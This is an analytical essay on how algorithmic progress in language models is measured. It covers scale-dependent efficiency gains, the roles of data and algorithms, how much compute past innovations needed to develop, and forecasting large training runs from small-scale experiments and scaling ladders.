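Gundlach and colleagues use an example to show that a rate of progress has no meaning without a reference algorithm. In the example, developers train a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which increases each time. The models' compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, making it more than 11 times larger after five years. Their gain over a dense Transformer stays constant at a factor of 2.

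Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much harder it would be to match each new model using the methods of 2012, and the second how much harder using an ordinary Transformer. A developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing from the 63%, because only the compute budget changed.

The 0% figure depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models save the same proportion at every budget. Under the formula Tian and colleagues fitted for a sparse model, the gain over a dense Transformer would grow by about 15% a year as budgets grew. The 63% figure is also approximate. The printed scaling laws give 48% if the LSTM has the growing budget and 73% if the Transformer has it.

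AI companies probably measure gains against more recent methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In an invented example from the paper, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, so the measured gain is a factor of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company would use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOPs. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at a constant budget is a factor of 2.5.

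Scale dependence inflates the result less when the reference is only one year old. Even for a change as scale-dependent as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, a year of budget growth at the historical rate multiplies the result by about 1.7. With the LSTM as the reference for seven years, the factor grows to about 46. Long-run estimates such as Ho and colleagues' are therefore much more susceptible to this inflation than a company's annual comparison would be.

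### Better data as a rival explanation

Measured progress is much faster than the visible changes to algorithms would suggest. Scale dependence is one possible explanation, and better training data is another. Epoch AI considers Beren Millidge's argument the best case for the data explanation. Millidge points out that "algorithmic progress" usually means whatever remains after accounting for compute, and that most of this remainder probably comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets that match the tested skills more closely. Labs have also spent heavily on text, problems and worked answers from paid experts.

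Millidge acknowledged that this was mostly an argument from experience, and proposed combining old and new training recipes with old and new datasets to see which change matters more. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in September 2026.

Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained combinations of recipes and datasets with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs, using the same tokenizer and context length throughout, and looked for the best model size at each budget. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

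At 10^19 FLOPs, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 a year, and the change in model recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year. Changing both together improved it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, which is less than the 44 that the separate gains would give if they multiplied.

That shortfall is surprising, because Patel and Han also found that the two kinds of improvement were nearly independent. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs, adding a fixed effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. Independent effects on scores produce gains that multiply only if scores rise in parallel straight lines with the logarithm of compute. The curves may not be parallel, which would mean that some of these gains depend on scale even within this range. Noise could also explain the shortfall,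 since most combinations were run only once.

Patel and Han warn that they probably overestimate the value of data by using small models, because strict filtering helps less in large runs. Much of the benefit of better recipes also doesn't appear in small runs. Many changes since 2019 kept large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and neither problem occurs in a run of 10^19 FLOPs. The comparison also leaves out tokenizers and changes that only make models more efficient to run.

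The advantage of data doesn't seem to vanish quickly, though. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that reported a tenfold efficiency gain from the DCLM-Baseline dataset, with most older web datasets within a factor of 3 of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. Mohri and colleagues forecast that raw text will overtake a common filter at about 10^30 FLOPs. The benchmarks may be a bigger concern. OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in English, and newer filters favour text that helps with such questions. The Pile, a broader dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText but might have done better on other tests.

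Some of the gain from data also comes from compute that someone else used to train or run another model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed. A small model trained on text written by a larger one also benefits from the larger model's compute.

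Byrnes divides progress into five parts, which helps to separate these effects:

1. Changes to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, Byrnes thinks these have brought a gain of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
2. Methods that let models handle long texts, which are probably important but hard to express as a gain.
3. Engineering for particular hardware, which lowers costs but has a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than fully used.
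4. Better data, including text from experts and from other models.
5. New kinds of training and ability, such as reasoning, which don't fit naturally on a scale of efficiency.

To test this account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from engineering, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from data. The last two multiply to 40 over seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year, close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured. But Byrnes chose the factors to show that the account could fit, so the nanochat figures alone don't confirm the split.

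Core algorithms may account for more progress than Byrnes thinks. A commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the team replied that their study covers only innovations up to early 2023. After such comments, Byrnes raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

### How uncertain the yearly rates are

A second weakness of Ho and colleagues' approach is that it assumes every lab is equally efficient at a given date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote in his 2026 review for Epoch AI that this is clearly false, and that the economist Parker Whitfill had shown the assumption could lead the study to overstate the rate of progress by up to a factor of nine.

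The bias can go either way. If small models attract attention mainly when their methods are unusually good, the data will make compute look less valuable than it is, and too much of the improvement will be attributed to the time term. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, compute will look more valuable than it is, and progress will look slower. Differences between labs seem to be large. According to a commenter on Byrnes's essay, DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark while using about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suspects the reason was Gopher's much larger collection of books. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes his company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data.

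MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability. It drew lines through the models that reached each level with the least compute, and found that requirements fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A reader objected that the result relies on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Starting from an inefficient model makes the next one look like a large advance. The estimate may still be right about how quickly other developers can match a new capability, which is different from how quickly the best methods improve.

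Ho's review lists these estimates along with one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds the two experimental ones:

| Source | Approach | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 |
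| MIRI | Compute for a fixed capability | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to the frontier | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Patel and Han | Experiments at 10^19 FLOPs | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The experiments' ranges are misleadingly narrow. Gundlach and colleagues' range comes only from varying the gap between two exponents by a quarter, and Patel and Han say their true uncertainty is larger than their error bars because they could tune only a few settings. The experiments also leave out post-training, which some of the higher estimates partly include.

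Ho's own best guess, with all training included, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says this seems suspicious because it implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose algorithms are not very different. He concludes that better data and scale dependence were both important, but that neither clearly explains the whole gain.

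### Gains without much growth in training compute

If growing budgets make old inventions look like new progress, measured progress should slow when budgets stop growing. Anthropic's recent models are a partial test of this. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOPs.

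The word "most" allows for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Compute per model could also have risen several-fold without reaching 10^26, so a ceiling is weak evidence about the trend.

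Anthropic's total use of compute also grew. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A fuller account of the statement, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), explains that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Some of the "algorithmic" progress in a final training run may therefore depend on compute that Anthropic used before the run began.

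Some of the recent gains clearly came from outside pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 140.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the original index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pretraining loss later improved too, from 0.250 for a model released in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal one in November. Without the compute figures for each model, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that improvement came from larger runs.

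The Transformer's gain over the LSTM doesn't grow when the compute budget is constant, so growing returns to old inventions can't explain any further improvement at that budget. A new scale-dependent method still could. If a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.2 in small runs and 5 at 10^25 FLOPs, a developer already training at 10^25 FLOPs gets the full factor of 5 on adopting it, without increasing compute. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent gains made without much extra training compute.

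Comparisons at equal compute show that a good part of measured progress doesn't come from larger budgets. Patel and Han found a gain of 1.57 a year with the budget held at 10^19 FLOPs. Epoch AI compared two models trained at a much larger scale with about the same compute, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model did far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 a year. The higher rate could mean that newer methods and data help more in larger runs, but the two comparisons used different benchmarks, and gpt-oss-20b had further training after pretraining.

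## How much compute past discoveries needed

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past progress to gains that grow with compute. This does not settle how much compute researchers needed to find those gains, because a method that is most valuable in the largest runs can still show a clear benefit in a small one.

### The case that major advances need large runs

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-e Guess*, sorted seven innovations into two classes. (Gundlach and colleagues cite this team as Sanderson and colleagues for their outside estimate of the Transformer's gain.) A "compute-independent" advance brings similar gains at low and high compute. A "compute-dependent" one helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. The team estimated most of the gains from figures in the original papers:

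| Innovation | Estimated CEG | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 10–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier tokens) | 4.8 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1 in training, 12 in generating text | Dependent |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention on a GPU) | 2–4 | Independent |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7 | Independent |
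| Layer normalization | 1.67 | Independent |

Josephson (2025), a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in the Epoch AI essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". If so, a researcher limited to small runs would miss most of the important advances.

Josephson also put the compute-dependent share of the total gain at perhaps 99%. That figure seems to come from multiplying the gains in the table within each class and comparing the products, which are roughly 340 to 2,700 for the dependent class and 6 to 11 for the independent one. On a logarithmic scale, which Gundlach and colleagues used to get their 88%, the dependent share is about three quarters.

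The team also ran experiments with scaled-down versions of GPT-2. Josephson's essay gives the model's size as about 165 million parameters, while the revised paper describes models of about 50 and 110 million. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a CEG of about 3.5 on the smaller model but only 1.8 on the larger one. This drop is unexpected, because the gains from these methods should be the same at every scale. But some of the runs stopped well before the models had finished learning, and a twofold difference in model size is too small to establish a trend.

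FlashAttention cut training time from 330 to 250 minutes without changing the number of FLOPs, because it performs the same calculation as ordinary attention and only moves data around the GPU more efficiently. The first version of the paper misleadingly gave it a CEG of 0.7 to 0.8, which would mean it made training less efficient. Foley and colleagues had estimated compute by multiplying the number of training steps by the share of the GPU's capacity in use, so a method that kept the GPU busier seemed to need more compute. Multiplying that share by training time instead gives almost the same total with and without FlashAttention.

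The experiments confirm that some methods help small models. They provide very little evidence about compute-dependent methods, because multi-query attention was the only one the team could test properly. Their model was too small for a mixture of experts, and they could not get sparse attention to run efficiently. Every model they trained was already a Transformer, so they could not measure the gain from that architecture.

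### Where the largest gains first appeared

Readers of the essay objected that it confuses whether an improvement works equally well in small runs with whether researchers can find it by using small runs. They pointed out that the first demonstrations of the Transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and multi-query attention used runs of about 10^19 FLOPs. A single H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, can do that much arithmetic in less than a day.

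The team's own figures support this objection for the Transformer. The smaller of the two original Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs in training and translated at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10^19, 23 times as much. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs and performed about as well as a group of models that used 52 times as much. The estimate of 10 to 50 therefore comes from small runs, and Gundlach and colleagues later measured a gain of about 7 with a thousandth of that compute.

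Josephson also counts an advance as compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scales and "continue or accelerate" at larger ones. The Transformer fits this definition well, at least for text. But LSTMs did better at small sizes in earlier research cited by Foley and colleagues and in Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, so whether the Transformer fits may depend on the task.

Mixture-of-experts layers were also first used at small scale. The 2017 version added experts to an LSTM, and Foley and colleagues note that it used about a thousandth of the compute per token of a later Transformer version but showed similar benefits. They concede that the method is not extremely compute-dependent. The experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier suggest that mixture-of-experts models start to outperform dense ones at roughly 10^17 FLOPs, a hundredth of the compute in the original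 demonstrations.

The team tested multi-query attention on the wrong measure, training loss, which nobody expected it to lower. A Transformer layer performs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and normally stores separate keys and values for each. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set, so the model has much less data to read each time it generates a token. The original 2019 experiments, on small models, had already measured the intended speedup, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per generated token.

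A researcher in 2019 could also have easily predicted, without an experiment, that multi-query attention would become more important as models grew. If a model has 64 heads, sharing one set of keys and values reduces the stored data to 1/64, whatever the model's size. This saving mattered more in larger models because memory was a tighter constraint.

A gain that varies with scale is therefore not a serious obstacle if it varies predictably. In principle, careful measurements could even identify a promising method that performs worse than the old one in small runs, if its loss falls faster as compute grows. Developers can already forecast some results of much larger training runs. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. However, that forecast was for a single training recipe,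 and choosing between two recipes requires an accurate forecast of the difference between them.

Supporters of the objection acknowledge that its three examples are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to find and confirm smaller improvements. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and multi-query attention are famous because their gains were large. Large gains are easier to notice, so researchers probably found these three earlier, and in smaller runs, than most other improvements. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies frequently discover gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and only occasionally 10. In the invented example at the start, a gain of 1.2 would lower the loss by about 0.02 at 10^18 FLOPs and 0.006 at 10^23.

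### Thirty-six innovations in two open models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers a broader sample of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from their predecessors. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, chose only innovations that developers had used, which excluded ideas that were merely popular in the research literature.

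For each innovation, Barnett read the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute used by every model trained for the paper, including ablations, and added up the estimates. The total for the Transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. Barnett also recorded the peak speed of the hardware where the paper disclosed it. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight P100s, which are GPUs from 2016.

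| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOPs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Grouped-query attention (groups of heads share keys and values) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention (stores keys and values in compressed form) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
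| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Several of the later entries refine older ideas. Grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention address the same memory problem as multi-query attention, and DeepSeekMoE is a mixture-of-experts design with smaller experts. Researchers first demonstrated the basic ideas at around 10^19 FLOPs but used hundreds or thousands of times as much compute to develop the versions in current models.

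Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval: 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett summarizes this as a doubling each year. Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth, since compute per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

Training budgets grew even faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year as given earlier, so published experiments shrank relative to the largest runs by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or roughly 30 over seven years. Researchers therefore had to extrapolate further, even though they used more compute to develop each innovation.

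### What half of the innovations means

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit, which matters for proposals to impose one. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, and about half used no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s.

Many of the 36 innovations do not reduce the FLOPs needed to reach a given loss. Nine took a negligible amount of compute to develop, and most of these are ways of dividing a training run among many GPUs. Dividing a run this way produces mathematically the same model as an undivided run, so the inventors needed a large cluster only briefly.

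Barnett's list is less encouraging without hardware efficiency and methods for distributing training. Of the 20 remaining innovations, which change the model, its data, the training procedure or the allocation of compute, only eight stayed within GPT-2's compute. These include seven of the eight introduced before 2022, but only one of the 12 introduced since, grouped-query attention, which was right at the limit.

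The hardware figure is probably too optimistic as well. Thirteen of the papers did not disclose enough information to estimate hardware capacity, and 12 of those used more compute than GPT-2. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about a week to perform 2 × 10^21 FLOPs and about a year to perform 10^23. Many of the recent innovations would therefore have been possible on that hardware only if their inventors had run far fewer experiments or waited much longer.

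But researchers with a large budget may use more compute than they need, because they have little reason to find the smallest experiment that would settle a question. Barnett's estimate of the compute Hoffmann and colleagues used to correct Kaplan's rule is about 300 times what Porian and colleagues later used to reach the same conclusion, though by then the answer was known. The sharp change after 2022 may therefore reflect larger budgets more than harder problems.

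### Failed ideas and later confirmation

Published experiments also leave out much of the compute used to make a discovery, because papers rarely report the ideas researchers tried before the one that worked. Barnett therefore treats the estimates as lower bounds on the compute researchers used.

The unpublished compute could easily be much larger than the published amount. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas with 10^18 FLOPs each, the best 100 with 10^20 each, and the best 10 with 10^22 each. If one idea succeeds, its own tests used about 10^22 FLOPs, while the whole search used 1.1 × 10^23, or 11 times as much. If the company publishes only the two smaller tests of the successful idea, the search used about 1,100 times the published compute. In this example, the ten largest tests use 90% of the compute, even though every idea first showed its promise in a small run.

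Researchers often confirm a method at larger scale after the original paper, and Barnett's totals usually exclude that compute. For two methods, the catalogue lists the original experiments and DeepSeek's later tests separately, which gives some idea of how much compute confirmation takes. The original experiments on "fill-in-the-middle" training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text, used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 to check the method. The original experiments on multi-token prediction used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, and DeepSeek used 1.7 × 10^23 to test its own version. DeepSeek evidently still needed large experiments of its own after the original results were published.

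Some of these large confirmation tests may be optional. If a company adopts a method without testing it at scale and the method fails, the company could waste a frontier training run, which takes far more compute than the test. Large tests can therefore be worth running even when results from small tests usually hold at scale. A developer with less at stake could reasonably skip some of the large tests.

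The catalogue also excludes innovations that companies keep secret. Those companies run the largest experiments, so their private methods may have needed more compute than the published ones. Open developers are likely to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

### How companies choose what to test

AI researchers describe a process much like the hypothetical search above. In a February 2025 interview that Foley and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that researchers look at many ideas and keep those "that seem to work well at small scale". They then test those ideas at medium scale and in larger experiments before adding several to the final recipe.

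The later stages are necessary because small runs produce the false positives that Alex Paino described in the remark quoted earlier. Paino spoke in OpenAI's recorded discussion of how it pretrained GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of that discussion, work began about a year before the training run, and the team wanted to be sure that each benefit would persist as the model grew. How different parts of the project scaled was still one of the team's bigger surprises.

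The consulting firm Timewell writes that OpenAI started from a configuration it knew to be stable and added new elements one by one, checking that each still helped as scale increased. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes with excerpts from the discussion, quotes a speaker as saying there were "a number of very large de-risking runs". OpenAI evidently did not rely on small runs alone to choose the final recipe, although some of the large runs may also have tested its hardware and software.

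The people who run these experiments disagree about how much more they could do at small scale. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Among other things, they considered how much faster experimental work would go if abundant AI labour allowed more careful planning and experiments ran at a smaller scale whenever possible. One researcher estimated 5%, another 15% to 20%, and a third a factor of 10. The other two gave no figure but expected a large effect.

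The interviewees agreed that small experiments were already standard practice, and said that the time needed to write the code usually limited these experiments more than compute did. They were less sure that many small experiments could replace a large one. One gave examples of techniques that may fail at small scale: training on human feedback, which Epoch AI also mentions, and generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones.

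Tom Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though researchers can now run few experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading company may consider an experiment on 100 H100s small, but in a week those GPUs can perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, 600 times the total for all the experiments in the original Transformer paper. Steady progress at such companies therefore doesn't show that researchers could have made the same discoveries with 10^19 FLOPs.

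Most known innovations showed some benefit in small runs, partly because of how researchers chose which ideas to pursue. Large tests catch ideas that look good in small runs but fail at scale, but companies rarely give a large test to an idea that looked bad in small runs. If an idea only helps at 10^23 FLOPs, researchers would usually drop it after the small runs, and it would not appear in any catalogue of successful innovations.

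## Predicting large training runs from small ones

A researcher who can't afford large training runs can test an idea at several small budgets and extend the trend to estimate whether the gain will hold at larger scale. Rules for adjusting a model's settings as it grows can make those tests fairer, and theory can sometimes predict how the benefit of a change will depend on scale.

### Scaling ladders

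A scaling ladder is a series of training runs at rising budgets, with a curve fitted to the results:

1. Choose several budgets, such as 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs.
2. At each budget, train models of different sizes and keep the lowest loss.
3. Fit L = E + A·C^(−α) to those losses, leaving out the largest budget.
4. Check the fit against the largest budget, then extend the curve to the target.

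To compare two methods, a researcher builds a ladder for each and calculates the CEG function from the two curves. Large developers work this way too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a "scaling-focused framework" for pretraining decisions.

The best-documented ladder is Delphi, from Marin, an open project at Open Athena. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin published a forecast of the final loss of its largest Delphi model before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOPs to train. The forecast used 1/300 of that compute and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

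Marin's later forecasts cover mixture-of-experts models. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model with 129 billion parameters, also trained with about 10^23 FLOPs, came within 1% of its published forecast. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project for recording research on model designs, reports that its fitted laws predicted the losses of larger runs to within 0.5%.

These small errors in loss correspond to much larger errors in compute. On the old method's curve in the invented example from the start, the loss at 10^23 FLOPs is 2.22, of which only 0.32 is reducible. An error of 0.2% in the loss then corresponds to about 15% of the compute, 0.5% to a factor of 1.4, and 1% to a factor of 2. Hall puts the theoretical speedup of the 129-billion-parameter model over Delphi's dense recipe at a factor of 6.7. A forecast that is off by 1% is easily accurate enough to show a gain of that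 size, but it could miss a gain of a factor of 1.5. Comparisons can be more accurate than single forecasts, because two methods fitted to the same text often share errors.

Forecasts from very small models can be much worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and tested it on models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, though the test was unusually demanding because some runs repeated their data 64 times. By comparison, doubling the compute at 10^18 FLOPs on the invented curve lowers the loss by only 2.3%. The forecasts may still be useful for judging how much more data would help, but they are far too rough for choosing between two optimizers.

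Marin's largest model so far has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. Hall wrote in early September that the run was matching its predictions, and pretraining finished on 5 November. However, the team changed the data mixture and lengthened the context during the run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that changing the data can change the scaling curve, so the final loss does not cleanly test the forecast from the original ladder of small runs.

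### Two ideas tested at three budgets

An accurate forecast for one method doesn't show which of two methods is better. Suppose a researcher is considering two methods for a run of 10^25 FLOPs. Method A has a gain of 1.5 at every scale. Method B has a gain of 0.8 at 10^19 FLOPs, so it reduces efficiency there, but its gain grows by a factor of 10^0.1 (about 1.26) with every tenfold increase in compute.

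| Budget (FLOPs) | Gain from A | Gain from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^19 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 10^20 | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 10^21 | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| 10^22 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| 10^23 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10^25 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

A researcher who ran only one test, at 10^19 FLOPs, would choose A and probably stop working on B. Tests at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs reveal B's slope. A is still ahead at all three budgets, so a researcher who relied on the largest test alone would also choose A. Only the trend shows that B should overtake A at about 5 × 10^21 FLOPs and be worth twice as much at 10^25. The three tests take about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOPs per method, or 0.01% of the final run, and three times that for A, B and the existing method together.

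The next table shows how problems that can occur in real tests change the forecast for B. Each forecast comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the three measured gains.

| Problem | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | Forecast for 10^25 | True gain at 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Random error of 10% in each test | 0.80 ± 10% | 1.01 ± 10% | 1.27 ± 10% | 1.6 to 6.2 | 3.2 |
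| B less well tuned in larger tests | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| B's growth slows steadily | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Random noise can cause a 10% error in the measured gain. At 10^20 FLOPs, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.006 in the loss, which is realistic for two runs. When the line is extended over four more orders of magnitude, this error gives the predicted gain a 95% range of 1.6 to 6.2. If A's trend also has to be estimated from equally noisy tests, the researcher would still rank B first about 94% of the time. Repeating every test four times halves the error and narrows the range to between 2.3 and 4.4.

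Noise in the smallest and largest tests affects the forecast most. If the test at 10^21 FLOPs overstates the gain by 10%, the forecast rises by 31%. The same overstatement at 10^19 lowers the forecast by 19%, and at 10^20 it raises the forecast by only 3%. Spreading the tests out to 10^17, 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs would take slightly less compute and reduce the uncertainty by more than a third, provided that the line is still straight at 10^17.

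**Poor tuning.** In the third row, the researcher tuned B well at 10^19 FLOPs and reused the settings, so B lost 10% of its efficiency at 10^20 and 20% at 10^21. This halves the forecast and makes B look hardly better than A. Tuning errors can also create a false slope. If A loses 20% of its efficiency at the smallest budget and 10% at the middle one, its measured gains are 1.20, 1.35 and 1.50, and extrapolating the line gives a gain of 2.3 at 10^25. A wider search for good settings helps, but repeating the same badly tuned runs doesn't, because every repeat has the same bias.

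**A bend in the curve.** In the last row, B's growth slows until it stops at 10^25 FLOPs. Within the tested range, the only sign of this slowdown is a gain of 1.03 instead of 1.01 at 10^20. If each test has a 10% error, reliably detecting that difference would take about 100 repeats at every budget. The repeats at 10^21 alone would use 10^23 FLOPs, enough for a direct test at that scale.

A bend that begins above 10^21 FLOPs is even worse. If B's gain stopped growing there, it would stay at 1.27 and A would be the better choice, but the three small tests would give the same results. This error is the hardest to remove with more small runs because it affects only budgets the researcher has not tested, whereas noise and poor tuning affect the measurements the researcher already has.

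### How much tuning small models need

Poor tuning may be the main reason small experiments have a bad reputation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. They could see no scaling law with 4 combinations, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

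Other choices mattered less than this search. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, although the way parameters were counted caused a large part of Kaplan's error. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the forecasts' squared error on the test models by 98%, but a recognizable law appeared even without this step.

Lourie and colleagues explain the result by measuring how sensitive models are to the choice of hyperparameters. They picked hyperparameters at random and counted how often the loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. As models grew, the number of hyperparameters that meaningfully affect the loss near the best settings fell, eventually to about one. If γ is that number and a researcher tries M random combinations, the expected gap from the best loss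 shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Doubling M cuts the gap to a quarter of its size when γ is 1, but only to about 70% when γ is 4.

A researcher should therefore search thoroughly for good settings at small sizes, where each run takes little compute, and make only small adjustments at larger ones. If data grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million or about 65,000 with 4 million.

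However, for four-character tokens, a tolerance of 0.1 bits per character is a loss difference of about 0.3 nats per token, several times the effect of a twofold gain in compute. Larger models may be easy to tune to within this tolerance but still need careful tuning when researchers compare two good methods.

### Carrying settings to larger models

Searching for the best settings at full size would take many large runs, so developers use small runs to choose them. One approach is to define the settings so that their best values stay the same as the model grows. The best-known example is maximal update parametrization, or μP.

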